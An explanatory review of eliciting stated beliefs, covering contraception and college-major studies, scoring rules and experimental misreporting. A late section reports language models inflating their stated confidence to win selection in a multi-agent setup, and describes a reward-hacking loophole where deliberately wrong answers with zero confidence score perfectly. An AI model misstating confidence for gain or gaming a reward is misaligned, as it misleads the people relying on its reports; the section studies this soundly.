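Miller and colleagues' model gives each outcome a weight, which expresses how much better or worse off a woman would be if it happened, and subtracts a term for the expected cost of the method. It also includes her age, education and religion, and whether her partner wants more children than she does. The researchers used a nested logit, a version of the logit model that groups similar options. Something the survey missed, such as a dislike of hormones, would affect a woman's view of injections, implants and the pill alike,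 but an ordinary logit would treat its effects on the three methods as unrelated.

A woman's expectation that her partner would approve was the strongest influence on her choice of method. The researchers then changed the beliefs in the model to see how contraceptive use would respond:

| Change in the model | Predicted rise in contraceptive use, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Every woman is certain that her partner would approve of each method | 7.5 |
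| Women who underestimate the risk of pregnancy without contraception learn the true risk | 2.7 |
| All costs, waiting times and doubts about supply disappear | 1.1 |

Correcting the women's large errors about how well hormonal methods work would have made almost no difference to what they chose. A researcher who had measured their beliefs but not their choices could not have known this, and might have recommended a campaign to correct the errors.

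One estimate fits less easily with expected utility. Women were not significantly more likely to choose a method because they thought it was better at preventing pregnancy, but they were less likely to go without contraception if they thought the risk without it was high. In a simple expected utility model, a pregnancy should count the same whichever method failed to prevent it, so both beliefs should matter in the same way. The researchers had to add the risk without contraception to the model as a separate influence. They suggest that women may expect to miss pills or be late for injections, which would make that risk relevant to every method. This is plausible, but the women may also have been following a simpler rule, such as using some method if they felt at risk and picking one their partner would accept.

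Because surveys rarely reward accuracy, studies like these depend on people answering carefully. Miller and colleagues used practice questions and checks instead of rewards. Fewer than 8 percent of the women at first gave a higher chance of pregnancy in the coming year than in the coming five years, which is impossible. The women also correctly expected more rain in January than in October. These checks show that most of them understood the task, though someone who understands how to answer with beans can still give little thought to later questions, such as those about side effects.

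### College majors and the problem of taste

People often expect to do well at what they enjoy, and this can mislead a researcher even if every report is accurate. Suppose two students are choosing between economics and history. Ana loves economics, expects it to pay $20,000 a year more than history, and puts her chance of majoring in economics at 88 percent. Ben has no preference and expects no difference in pay, so he puts his chance at 50 percent. A researcher who compares them might attribute the whole gap to money. But suppose Ana then learns that economics pays only $10,000 more, and lowers her chance only to 86 percent. On the log-odds scale that the logit model uses, money accounts for about a fifth of the original gap between Ana and Ben, and Ana's taste for economics accounts for the rest.

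Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, did this with undergraduates at New York University. They asked each student about the earnings, ability, working hours and marriage prospects she would expect with each major, and for the probability that she would graduate in it. They then gave the students accurate information about graduates in the population and asked the questions again a few minutes later. Their equation for each major k, compared with a reference major, was:

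log odds of k = α × (difference in log ability) + (difference in expected utility after graduation) + (difference in taste) + error

Tastes are unlikely to change in a few minutes, so subtracting the first set of answers from the second removes their effect and shows how much the choice depends on expected earnings. When a student expected to earn 10 percent more from a major in every period of her working life, her probability of choosing it rose by only about 0.3 to 0.7 percent. The estimated effect from the first set of answers alone was much larger. Taste was the dominant influence, and more so for third-year students than for new students.

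Nobody could have paid the students for accuracy about their own earnings, which would not be known for many years. A more serious limitation is that the students' choices were also self-reported. A student who has just lowered her expected earnings in economics may feel that she should also lower her stated chance of majoring in it, whether or not her actual choice will change. The response was small, so this effect was probably not very strong, but only the students' later choices of major could rule it out.

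### Errors in the answers

Someone who states a 30 percent chance may mean exactly 30, or something between 25 and 35. Manski reports that people round less near 0 and 100, where they tend to use single percentage points, and that their answers cluster at 50. The method of asking can also force people to round. Each of the Mozambican women's 20 beans stood for 5 percent, so a woman who knew exactly how rarely implants fail would have had to round to zero.

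An answer of 50 percent is especially hard to interpret. Psychologists have suggested that some people say "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea. If the insurance buyer means 50 percent literally, a risk-neutral person with her beliefs would also buy. If she means that the chance could be anything, we can infer almost nothing about her attitude to risk from her purchase.

Manski and Francesca Molinari studied how each person rounded their answers across a set of questions in the 2006 Health and Retirement Study. A few people used only 0, 50 and 100, while about 12 percent gave at least one answer that was not a multiple of five. Manski and Molinari proposed using these habits to replace each answer with an interval. If someone who answers only in multiples of ten says 20, they might believe anything from 15 to 25. This range matters for the insurance policy because the expected loss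 could be below or above the premium.

Even errors that average out to zero will bias the estimates. Suppose each report is the person's belief plus an independent error. In a linear model, the estimated effect of the belief on the choice is the true effect multiplied by the share of the variation in reports that comes from beliefs:

estimated effect = true effect × (variance of beliefs) / (variance of beliefs + variance of errors)

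If the variance of beliefs is 0.04 and that of the errors is 0.01, beliefs account for 0.04/0.05, or 80 percent, of the variance in reports. So if a belief that is 10 points higher raises the purchase rate by 5 points, the researcher will find a rise of only 4. This effect, which statisticians call attenuation, occurs because people with very high reports tend to have positive errors, so their beliefs, and hence their choices, are less extreme than their answers.

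Choices usually depend on differences between options, and attenuation can be worse for differences than for the beliefs themselves. Suppose that women's beliefs about two contraceptives each have a variance of 0.04, and that the correlation between them is 0.75. The difference between the two beliefs then has a variance of 0.04 + 0.04 − 2 × 0.03 = 0.02. If the measurement errors are independent and their variances also add up to 0.02, the estimated effect shrinks to half its true size. Miller and colleagues point out that if a woman understates her partner's approval of every option by the same amount, the error cancels when the model compares them.

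The same arithmetic applies to comparisons over time. Wiswall and Zafar subtracted the students' first answers from their second, which removed the effect of tastes but may have left a larger share of noise in the data. Some of the fall in their estimate could therefore be attenuation, in which noise pulls an estimate toward zero. However, any error that a student repeated a few minutes later would have cancelled out along with her tastes.

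### Repeated questions and measurement equations

The simplest remedy is to ask more than once. Averaging two reports with independent errors halves the error variance to 0.005, and the estimated effect rises from 80 to 89 percent of its true size. A better method uses the covariance between the two reports, which estimates the variance of the belief itself because independent errors contribute nothing to it. The researcher can use this estimate to calculate the 80 percent, then divide the estimated 4 points by it to get back to 5. But people remember their answers, and if they repeat the first one to seem consistent, the errors are no longer independent and the correction will be too small.

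A more ambitious remedy is to treat the belief as an unobserved number and estimate two equations together. A measurement equation describes how beliefs produce reports, and the choice model describes how they produce choices. For each person, the likelihood is:

L = sum over possible beliefs b of Pr(b) × Pr(her report given b) × Pr(her choice given b)

Suppose that beliefs average 50 percent and that the variances are 0.04 and 0.01, as before. If someone reports 30 percent, the best linear estimate of her belief, without using her choice, is 50 − 0.8 × 20 = 34 percent. The measurement equation can also include rounding, by letting a report of 30 percent come from any belief between 25 and 35 percent.

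With this method, a person's choice helps determine the estimate of their belief. If two people both report 30 percent and only one buys insurance, the buyer will get the higher estimate. This is sensible for predicting what they will do next. But the researcher can't then cite the agreement between estimated beliefs and choices as evidence that beliefs drive choices, because the estimation assumed that they do. The more noise the measurement equation allows, the closer the method comes to inferring beliefs from choices alone.

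### People without a precise belief

Some people round because they have no exact number in mind. Manski suggested letting them answer with either a single percentage or a range. Someone who has no idea could then answer "0 to 100 percent", and someone who still answers 50 percent presumably means it.

Manski and Molinari asked 552 members of an American survey panel for their chance of living to 75, and then whether the answer was exact or rounded. According to Manski, 264 said it was exact and 288 said they had rounded or approximated. When asked what they had in mind, 248 of the 288 gave a range, and the ranges were 17.6 percentage points wide on average. Nearly half the sample therefore had a range in mind when they gave a single number, and it may be wrong to model their answers as one true belief plus an error term.

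Putting a range into a choice model requires assuming how people use it. Suppose the insurance buyer says that her chance of a loss is between 10 and 30 percent. If she is neutral towards risk, she buys if she prepares for the worst and acts on 30 percent, doesn't buy if she hopes for the best and acts on 10 percent, and is indifferent if she takes the midpoint, where her expected loss equals the premium. Her purchase could therefore reflect either aversion to risk or caution about not knowing the risk. The range describes her belief more accurately, but it brings back part of the identification problem that asking for her belief was supposed to solve. Miller and colleagues kept to single probabilities partly for this reason, and partly because their survey was already long.

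### What a good fit leaves open

A model that uses stated beliefs can predict choices very well even if people do not act on the probabilities they state. The 200 insurance customers stated risks of 10 and 30 percent and appeared to be neutral towards risk. Suppose that they acted on probabilities of 5 and 15 percent, doubled them when they answered, and gave a loss twice the weight of its money value. The product of weight and probability would be the same, so the model would fit exactly as well, but it would estimate the weight as 1 instead of 2 because the stated probabilities were doubled.

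People might exaggerate in this way because they confuse how likely an event is with how bad it would be. The economist John Cochrane conjectured that investors do this when they report expected returns, treating painful outcomes as more probable than they are. Manski knew of no research that had tested the idea, but he found a possible case in his own survey. Men put their chance of being burgled in the coming year at 16 percent on average and women at 17 percent, while the rates people actually reported were 5 and 3 percent. But the same survey found no such pessimism about losing a job or health insurance, which are also frightening, so if people do mix fear into their probabilities, they don't do it consistently.

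Women's choice of contraceptive may also have influenced the beliefs they reported. In Mozambique, women using injections, the pill, implants or condoms were more confident than other women that their partners approved of that method. Miller and colleagues interpret this as a sign that women choose what their partners will accept, but the interviews took place after the women had chosen. Some partners may have come to accept a method because the women were already using it, and some women may have persuaded themselves that their partners approved. Either would produce a large weight on approval in the model and make the predicted gain of 7.5 points from universal approval too high.

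Miller and colleagues tested the effect of changing a belief by telling some women, at the end of their interviews, that 17 out of 20 sexually active women who use no contraception will become pregnant within a year. Among women who had put their own risk below 85 percent, the stated risk rose by 23.5 percentage points and the share intending to use contraception rose by 4.4 points. The model had predicted that a change in belief of that size would raise actual use by 4.8 points.

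This gives some support to the causal reading, though intending to use contraception is not the same as using it. The results are harder to explain for the women who had put their risk above 85 percent. They lowered their stated risk after hearing the message, but their intentions did not fall. Perhaps a risk of 85 percent is enough to justify contraception, so a higher belief makes no difference. That would be consistent with beliefs causing choices, but not with a model in which each additional point of risk has the same effect.

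### Predicting behaviour under a new policy

To explain choices people have already made, a researcher only needs to know what they believed at the time. Predicting what they would do under a new policy is harder, because the policy may change their beliefs. Manski considers this a large subject that economists know little about.

Suppose the insurer raises the premium from 20 to 25. With the weights estimated earlier and beliefs unchanged, the model predicts that purchases will fall from 50 to about 40 percent. But customers may take the higher price as a sign that losses have become more common. If each customer raises her estimate of the probability of a loss by 5 percentage points, the increase in expected loss equals the increase in the premium, and sales stay at 50 percent. Both predictions use the same preferences and the same original reports, so even perfect measurements of these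 would not help the researcher decide which prediction is right.

Psychologists have studied how people revise probabilities, mostly by giving them tidy statistical problems. Manski doubts that the results apply to daily life, where people have to make sense of government announcements, news reports and their own experience. Researchers can measure how expectations change by surveying the same people over time, or by giving respondents new information and repeating the question. Delavande used the second approach with a hypothetical new contraceptive. She expressed each woman's revision as the random sample of users that would have led a statistician to revise a probability by the same amount, which gave her a common scale for comparing how strongly the women responded.

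Experiments like this show how people respond to a message an interviewer reads to them, but people may pay less attention to a poster in a clinic, or trust it less. Manski thinks economists will also have to hold long, loosely structured conversations with small groups to find out what people notice and how they interpret it.

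## Whether rewarding accuracy makes reports truthful

The choice models above work only if people report their beliefs faithfully, but neither the women in Mozambique nor the students in New York had anything to gain by answering well. Laboratory experimenters usually pay for accuracy with a proper scoring rule, under which people maximise their expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Glenn Brier proposed the most common such rule in 1950 to give weather forecasters a reason to be honest.

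### The quadratic scoring rule

Suppose the walker reports a probability r that it will rain tomorrow. As a share of the largest possible prize, the quadratic scoring rule pays her:

- 1 − (1 − r)² if it rains
- 1 − r² if it doesn't

In each case she loses the square of her error. If her true probability of rain is p, her expected payment is:

p × (1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p) × (1 − r²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

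Her report appears only in the last term, which is zero when r equals p and reduces the payment otherwise, so she does best by telling the truth. If she believes the probability is 0.8, reporting 0.8 earns her 0.84 on average, reporting 0.7 earns 0.83, and reporting 0.6 earns 0.80.

Without the squares, the rule would reward exaggeration. If it paid r in rain and 1 − r in dry weather, someone who believed the chance of rain was 0.6 would expect 0.52 from reporting 0.6 and 0.60 from reporting 1. Such a linear rule is therefore called improper.

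Many other rules are proper. *Belief Elicitation in the Lab* (Schotter and Trevino, 2013) gives a general recipe based on a convex curve g(r), one that bends upwards everywhere. The rule pays g(r) + (1 − r) × g′(r) if the event happens and g(r) − r × g′(r) if it doesn't, where g′ is the slope of the curve. The expected payment is then g(r) + (p − r) × g′(r), which is the height at p of the straight line that touches the curve at r. A convex curve lies above all such lines except where they touch it, so the expected payment is highest when r = p. The quadratic rule comes from the curve 1 − r(1 − r). The logarithmic rule, another common choice, pays according to the logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened.

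People respond to the difference between proper and improper rules, though not always at once. Schotter and Trevino describe an experiment in which Nelson and Bessler asked subjects to forecast a series of numbers, using only subjects who had tested as risk-neutral. Forecasts under an improper linear rule and a proper quadratic rule were similar for the first 15 rounds and differed only later. Palfrey and Wang asked observers to predict the moves of players in a game. Observers on a linear rule gave the most extreme probabilities and forecast less well than those on proper rules.

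A weakness of the quadratic rule is that small lies cost little. Misstating a belief by 10 percentage points lowers the expected payment by 1 percent of the prize, or 8 cents if the prize is $8. Even a mild motive to misreport can outweigh that loss.

### The distortion from risk aversion

Dislike of risk is one such motive. Suppose the walker believes that the chance of rain is 0.80, and that her utility is the square root of the money she receives, so that each extra dollar is worth less to her than the last. She then chooses r to maximise:

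0.8 × √(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.2 × √(1 − r²)

If she reports 0.80, she gets 0.96 of the prize in rain and 0.36 in dry weather, for an expected utility of 0.904. If she reports 0.74, she gets 0.93 and 0.45, for an expected utility of 0.907, which is about the best she can do. She accepts slightly less in rain, the likely case, to get more in dry weather, much as she would by buying insurance.

Offerman and colleagues derived a formula for the best report under any utility function u:

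r = p / (p + (1 − p) × u′(1 − r²) / u′(1 − (1 − r)²))

Here u′ is the extra utility of a little more money. When r is above one half, the payment is smaller in dry weather, so extra money is worth more then. The ratio of the two u′ terms is therefore above 1, and the report falls below the belief. By symmetry, a belief of 0.20 becomes a report of 0.26, while a belief of one half is reported unchanged. Armantier and Treich tested this prediction with 30 events whose true probabilities they knew and found that, as predicted, people's reports were too close to one half.

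In the formula, p can also stand for the weight a person gives to a probability. Someone who treats an 80 percent chance as if it were 70 percent will report 0.70 even if she is risk-neutral.

In a choice model, this distortion makes beliefs appear to affect choices more than they do, whereas random error in the answers makes them appear to affect choices less. Suppose that people who believe 80 percent are 30 percentage points more likely to buy insurance than people who believe 20 percent, so each point of belief raises purchases by half a point. If the two groups report 74 and 26 percent, their stated beliefs differ by only 48 points, and the researcher will conclude that each point raises purchases by about 0.63 points.

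### Paying in chances instead of money

Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui's remedy, the binarised scoring rule, keeps the prize fixed and uses the report to set the chance of winning it. After the event, the experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1 and awards the prize if the squared error is smaller than that number. If the walker reports 0.8, her chance of winning is 96 percent if it rains and 36 percent if it stays dry. Her overall chance is 84 percent, again the highest she can get.

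Since she receives either the whole prize or nothing, how she values amounts in between no longer matters. She still has to prefer a higher chance of winning to a lower one, and to combine her uncertainty about the weather with the two chances of winning into a single probability, which economists call reducing a compound lottery. Hossain and Okui tested the rule with an urn whose contents their subjects knew. Reports were closer to the true probabilities than under the ordinary quadratic rule, especially among risk-averse subjects.

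The matching-probability mechanism, which Karni analysed in 2009, turns the comparison of bets and lotteries into a single question. The walker states a number r, and the experimenter draws a number t at random between 0 and 1. If t is no higher than r, she gets a ticket that wins the prize if it rains. If t is higher, she gets a lottery that wins the same prize with probability t. Her overall chance of winning is:

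r × p + (1 − r) × (1 + r)/2 = (1 + p²)/2 − (r − p)²/2

Her chance of winning is highest when r equals p. If she overstates her belief, she will sometimes hold the ticket when the lottery would have been better. If she understates it, she will sometimes get the lottery when the ticket would have been better. The assumptions are much the same as for the binarised rule, but the incentive is half as strong, since an error of 10 points lowers her chance of winning by only half a percentage point. Karni compared the mechanism to an auction with a rising price, where a bidder does best by staying in until the price reaches her own valuation.

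Neither mechanism helps when the prize is worth more to someone in one kind of weather, as it is to the walker who needs a taxi in the rain.

Researchers can also accept distorted reports and correct them afterwards. Offerman and colleagues first pay each person for reporting probabilities that the experimenter has already told them. If someone reports 0.74 when the known probability is 0.80, then when they report 0.74 for rain, they presumably believe the probability is 0.80. Andersen and colleagues estimate how a person values risk and weighs probabilities, and use the estimates to infer the belief behind the report.

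Corrections like these require the researcher to specify equations for utility and probability weighting, and to assume that people distort their own beliefs the same way they distort probabilities they are given. They also cannot recover what someone believes if she answers 50 percent to everything. When the correction relies on a person's choices among lotteries, the researcher is still partly inferring that person's beliefs from choices.

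### Hedging between the belief task and the choice task

Experimenters who compare beliefs with choices usually pay for both, which gives participants another reason to misreport their beliefs. Suppose two players each choose A or B and get $10 each if they choose the same. One of them thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other will choose A, and she can earn another $10 by predicting the other's choice correctly. If she chooses A, predicting A gives her a 60 percent chance of $20 and otherwise nothing, while predicting B gives her $10 for certain. With square-root utility, the certain $10 is worth 3.16 and the gamble only 2.68, so she will predict B even though she thinks A is more likely.

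The usual solution is to pay for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random. Predicting A then gives her a 60 percent chance of $10, and predicting B gives her a 50 percent chance, so she has no reason to hedge, however much she dislikes risk.

Blanco and colleagues compared paying for both tasks with paying for only one. In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a game in which one player decides whether to cooperate and the other then responds, they found no significant difference in choices or beliefs. They then used a game and a linear scoring rule that made the hedge easier to see. When they paid for both tasks, 32.5 percent of decisions were hedges, compared with 15.4 percent when they paid for one. Since some answers look like hedges even when there is nothing to gain from hedging, the difference of 17 percentage points is a better estimate of the problem than the 32.5 percent. The problem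 seems serious enough to justify paying for one task, which costs nothing, but probably not to discredit older experiments in which the hedge was hard to spot.

### When people know exactly what they will be paid

The binarised rule became popular because its assumptions are weak. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether it works in practice. They showed students at the University of Pittsburgh a red urn and a blue urn, told them the probability that a random draw would select the red one, and asked them to report it. An honest participant only had to repeat a number from the screen. The prize was $8, and participants did this for ten rounds.

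The researchers told all participants that honest reports would give them the best chance of winning, but varied how much they revealed about the payments. Any report other than the given probability counted as false.

| Treatment | What participants learned about the payments | False reports, all probabilities | False reports when the probability was not 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The chance of winning with each urn, for any report they considered | 41.5% | 52.8% |
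| Calculator | The same, plus a tool that worked out the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No information | Only that honesty was best and that the prize was $8 | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Feedback, rounds 1 and 2 | The chances their own reports had earned, after each round | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Feedback, rounds 9 and 10 | The same | 34.2% | 40.6% |

Participants who knew the incentives made false reports roughly twice as often as those who did not. With full information, 85 percent of participants misreported at least once, and the average false report was off by about 17 percentage points. Most false reports erred towards 50 percent. Risk aversion did not predict who misreported.

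The numbers on the screen may explain why people did this. Suppose someone knows that red has a 99 percent chance but reports 89 percent. Her chance of winning rises from 2 to 21 percent if the urn is blue, and falls only from 99.99 to 98.79 percent if it is red. This looks worthwhile to anyone who doesn't weigh the two changes by how likely each urn is. Some participants noticed that a report of 50 percent gave them a 75 percent chance of winning with either urn, and liked the security. The calculator, which did the weighing for them, removed the tendency to report closer to 50 percent, though false reports remained common.

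In another treatment, Danz and colleagues dropped the belief question and asked people to choose among the pairs of chances that the rule offers. A large majority failed to choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning, which makes it hard to attribute untruthful reports to the wording of the belief question.

Misreporting of this kind can change a study's conclusions. Niederle and Vesterlund found in 2007 that men were more likely than women to enter a competition, partly because men were more overconfident about their ranking. Danz and colleagues repeated the experiment with the binarised rule. When participants did not know the payment details, the same gap in stated confidence appeared and helped explain who competed. When participants knew the details, the gap disappeared, and stated confidence no longer helped explain the choice. Men competed more in both versions, so a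 researcher with only the second set of reports would have attributed the difference to something other than beliefs.

The urn experiment tests reporting rather than belief, because participants were shown the correct probability. People who have to form their own probability might respond differently to the incentives. But participants also made two more guesses in each round after seeing balls drawn from the urn, and these showed a similar pattern.

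Later work has mostly supported the finding. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalyses the original data and reports that the results hold up under robustness checks. The problem also occurs outside the binarised rule. In an experiment in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022), revealing the incentives of a matching-type mechanism also increased false reports. Participants spent equally long on the task in all treatments, so Sun attributes the errors to misunderstanding rather than lack of effort. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a review of such tests, concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

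### Whether paying is better than just asking

The participants who knew least about the payments reported most honestly, but they could still win $8, so these results don't show that experimenters should stop paying for accuracy. Showing that would require a comparison with people who get nothing for accuracy, and the evidence from such comparisons is mixed.

In an experiment on contributions to a public good, Gächter and Renner found that paying people for accuracy made their beliefs about others' contributions more accurate. But Offerman and Sonnemans found that people paid a flat fee worked as hard at learning about the event as people paid by the quadratic rule, and predicted it just as well. When Armantier and Treich made the rewards hypothetical, reports were less biased towards one half but varied more. Healy and Kagel also list noise as a drawback of unpaid questions, along with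 default answers such as 50 percent.

If this pattern is right, payment mainly makes people more attentive, but it also introduces some bias if they study the formula. In a choice model, errors from inattention and errors from studying the formula bias the estimated effect of beliefs in opposite directions. For an easy question about someone's own life, an unpaid answer may well be better. For a question that takes effort, a sensible compromise is to pay people, tell them truthfully that honesty gives the best chance of winning, and offer the formula to anyone who asks. Only one of the 60 participants in the no-information treatment asked for it.

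Under this compromise, subjects are told that honesty pays but never see the scoring formula, so they have to trust the experimenter rather than respond to the mathematics. The scoring rule now serves only to make the experimenter's statement true. Schotter and Trevino point out that some subjects may not believe the statement.

### Telling a language model that it will be scored

A language model cannot spend money an experimenter offers it, and Yamin and colleagues note that it is hard to give a model any credible incentive. Researchers can write in the prompt that they will score the answer. They can also train the model, using the score to change its weights. A sentence in a prompt is only more text for the model to continue, whereas training changes how the model responds to later prompts, whether or not they mention a score.

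Yamin and colleagues tried the sentence in the prompt. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a condition, such as structural heart disease or diabetes. A second version of the prompt added that they would evaluate the answer by the squared difference between the estimate and the true outcome. They compared the change in the models' answers with how much the answers varied when they repeated the original prompt. These are the averages over four medical tasks, in percentage points:

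| Model | Typical change with the scoring prompt | Typical spread when repeating the plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 7.0 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 21.8 | 9.7 |

For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, announcing the score made no more difference than asking again. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed by 21.8, well above what chance would produce. The change column is a root-mean-square difference and the spread column is a standard deviation, so two unrelated answers with a spread of 9.7 would differ by about 13.7 by chance. On the diabetes task, Llama's answers varied by only 4 points when the researchers repeated the plain prompt, but changed by 25 points when they mentioned the score.

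The models in the first three rows may have kept their answers because they were already reporting their best estimates or because they ignored the sentence, so these rows are not evidence of honesty. Llama's response is no easier to interpret, because any extra text might have changed its answers. A more informative test would announce a rule with a different best answer. Under a penalty equal to the absolute error, for example, someone who believes 80 percent does best by reporting 100 percent. If a model moved towards 0 and 100 under that rule but not under squared error, it would be responding to the incentive and not merely to the presence of a warning.

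*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test because its models had a reason to exaggerate. Six models each propose an answer and state how confident they are that it is relevant, and a coordinator forwards only the two answers with the highest stated confidence. The researchers recorded each model's initial confidence, then kept its answer and evidence fixed and asked it to report again under various payoffs described in the prompt.

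When the prompt rewarded a model only for being selected, its stated confidence rose by an average of 22 percentage points compared with a neutral request to report again. About 96 percent of the models that could gain by raising their stated confidence above the cutoff for selection did so. When the researchers added a quadratic score to the payoff, the average increase was only 7 points, but 52 percent still crossed the cutoff.

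A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only if the score is the whole payoff. Suppose a model is 60 percent confident but must report at least 65 percent to be selected. Reporting 65 percent lowers its expected score by 0.05², or 0.0025 of the maximum, so exaggerating is worthwhile if the benefit of selection is greater than that. Giving the score more weight narrows the range of confidence levels at which exaggerating is worthwhile but never eliminates it, because the loss in score shrinks with the square of the exaggeration while the benefit of selection stays the same.

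Zhou and colleagues also gave the models a tool that listed the expected payoff of every possible report. With the same combination of score and selection benefit, 75 percent crossed the cutoff. When the researchers subtracted the selection benefit from the payoff, so that honesty was best again, the figure fell to 2 percent. The calculator in the Pittsburgh experiment had likewise made reports more honest when honesty was the best strategy, but the models' tool also helped them exaggerate when exaggeration had the higher expected payoff.

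These results show that payoffs described in a prompt can affect what a model reports, but it is less clear that they show the model reporting its belief truthfully. Zhou and colleagues treat the initial confidence as the belief, although that number is also a report. If it was inaccurate or unrelated to the model's decisions, the best of their payoff schemes would only get the model to repeat it. A model might also choose the highest number from a list of payoffs simply because it was instructed to maximise its payoff, so the experiment does not show that the model wants anything.

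### Training with the score as the reward

Developers can instead use a scoring rule in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes higher-scoring outputs more probable. The model answers a question and states its confidence, a grader checks whether the answer is correct, and the training program computes the score and adjusts the model's weights. This process repeats over many questions. Here the reward is a number in the training program, and the model doesn't have to want it or know about it.

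Suppose a model answers a certain type of question correctly 70 percent of the time but always says it is 90 percent confident. Its average quadratic score is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.75. If it said 70 percent, its average score would be 0.79. Training should therefore lower its stated confidence on such questions. Standard training uses average scores, so risk aversion does not pull the reports towards one half.

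The quadratic score has a loophole when the model also chooses the answer. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence of zero gets a perfect score of 1. To prevent this, a developer can add a point for each correct answer. If an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model reports p, its expected reward is:

p + 1 − p(1 − p) = 1 + p²

The expected score rises with p, the probability that the answer is correct, so the model now does best to give the answer most likely to be correct and state its confidence accurately. Adding a point for a correct answer doesn't have the same effect under the logarithmic rule. An honest answer with a 50 percent chance of being correct would earn 0.5 + ln(0.5), or about −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

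A good score requires more than calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, events to which it assigns a 20 percent probability happen 20 percent of the time. Suppose half of a group of patients have a 5 percent risk of a disease and the other half have a 35 percent risk. A model that assigns 20 percent to every patient is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.84 on average, while one that assigns each patient the correct risk for their half scores 0.8625. Training on the score therefore rewards the use of whatever information the model has about the outcome.

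Rewarding accuracy could also make a report more useful for explaining decisions. If a model uses a symptom to choose a treatment but ignores it when stating a probability, including the symptom in the probability will usually improve the score. Ideally, the report would contain all the model's information about the outcome. Sufficiency requires less, only the information the model used in deciding. The method also needs outcomes that somebody can check, so it does not by itself solve what AI researchers call eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can verify the answer.

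An accuracy score depends only on the report and the outcome, not on the model's decisions. Two models that give the same reports therefore get the same score, even if one acts on its reports and the other decides by an unrelated rule. Training on reports may also change decisions, because both depend on the same weights, but the score does not require them to change together.

The overconfident medical agent described at the start shows how this could mislead a developer. It is right 90 percent of the time but acts as though it were right 99 percent of the time. Suppose training teaches it to say "90 percent" when asked for its confidence, but leaves its decisions as they were. Its report is now accurate, but it still doesn't ask the patient a follow-up question. A developer who puts the reported 90 percent into a choice model will calculate that a question would prevent 10 units of harm,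 and conclude that the agent counts the burden on the patient as more than 10, when it actually counts it as 2. Before the training, the report of 99 percent would have revealed the agent's overconfidence. Afterwards, the developer would try to correct the agent's concern for the patient's time instead of its overconfidence.

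## Whether people choose as their stated beliefs imply

People might also report a probability accurately and then decide on some other basis. The strongest sceptical view of stated beliefs is that people think separately when they report and when they choose, so even an honest person may not base her choice on the probability she stated.

Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, describe how this could happen. Someone facing a decision may notice that she is inclined towards one action without being aware of any expectations behind the inclination. If an experimenter then asks her for a probability, she has to work out what she must have been expecting. Like an economist inferring her belief from her behaviour, she is estimating it from incomplete evidence, and her estimate isn't necessarily better than the economist's. She may not have used a belief at all.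 In some models of learning, people repeat whatever has worked well before without predicting anything, but a person who chooses this way can still give a probability when asked.

A scoring rule gives a person a reason to report her best estimate, but that estimate may still have played no part in her choice.

### Computing a best response

The usual test is whether a person's action is the best response to her stated belief, meaning the action with the highest expected payoff given that belief. Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, used a game in which two players each choose Green or Red. Each cell lists the first player's payoff in points, then her opponent's.

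| | Opponent chooses Green | Opponent chooses Red |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses Green | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| First player chooses Red | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

If the first player states a probability q that her opponent will choose Green, her expected payoffs are:

- Green: 6q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 3q
- Red: 3q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 2q

Green is the better choice whenever q is above 0.4. For example, if she says 60 percent, Green is worth 4.8 points and Red 3.8, so choosing Red would count as a failure to best respond.

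This test is coarse. Someone who believes 90 percent but says 50 will pass, because Green is the best choice at either number. Someone who believes 42 percent, says 38 and chooses Green will fail, although her report is off by only 4 points. A player who chooses at random will pass half the time in a game with two actions and a third of the time in a game with three.

### Reports against records of past play

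In Nyarko and Schotter's main experiment, 28 students at New York University played this game for 60 rounds, each with the same opponent throughout. A point was worth 5 cents. Before each choice, the students wrote down how likely their opponent was to choose each colour, and they earned up to 10 cents for accuracy under a quadratic scoring rule.

Students in Nyarko and Schotter's experiment chose the best response to their stated belief in almost 75 percent of rounds. The researchers also inferred the students' beliefs from the opponent's past moves, either by averaging all of them or by assuming that the opponent would repeat the last one. The students' choices were best responses to these inferred beliefs only about 55 percent of the time, little better than chance.

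The stated beliefs varied widely from round to round, while the average of past moves settled down. The beliefs predicted the opponent's moves slightly less accurately than that average by one measure, but more accurately by other reasonable measures. Asking a player for her beliefs was therefore of uncertain value for predicting her opponent, but it clearly helped predict her own choices. It would be odd for her stated beliefs and choices to shift together if they came from unrelated thinking.

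Even when people's choices match their stated beliefs, the choice they were leaning towards could have influenced the belief they stated. A student who already wants to choose Green may write down a high chance of Green to justify that choice, and asking for the belief first doesn't rule this out.

### Games that people play only once

Costa-Gomes and Weizsacker (2008), in *Stated beliefs and play in normal-form games*, had people play 14 games that were new to them, with three actions for each player, and state how likely their opponent was to choose each action. Nobody learned any results until the end, so players had no past moves to go by and had to reason about each other. On average, people failed to best respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games.

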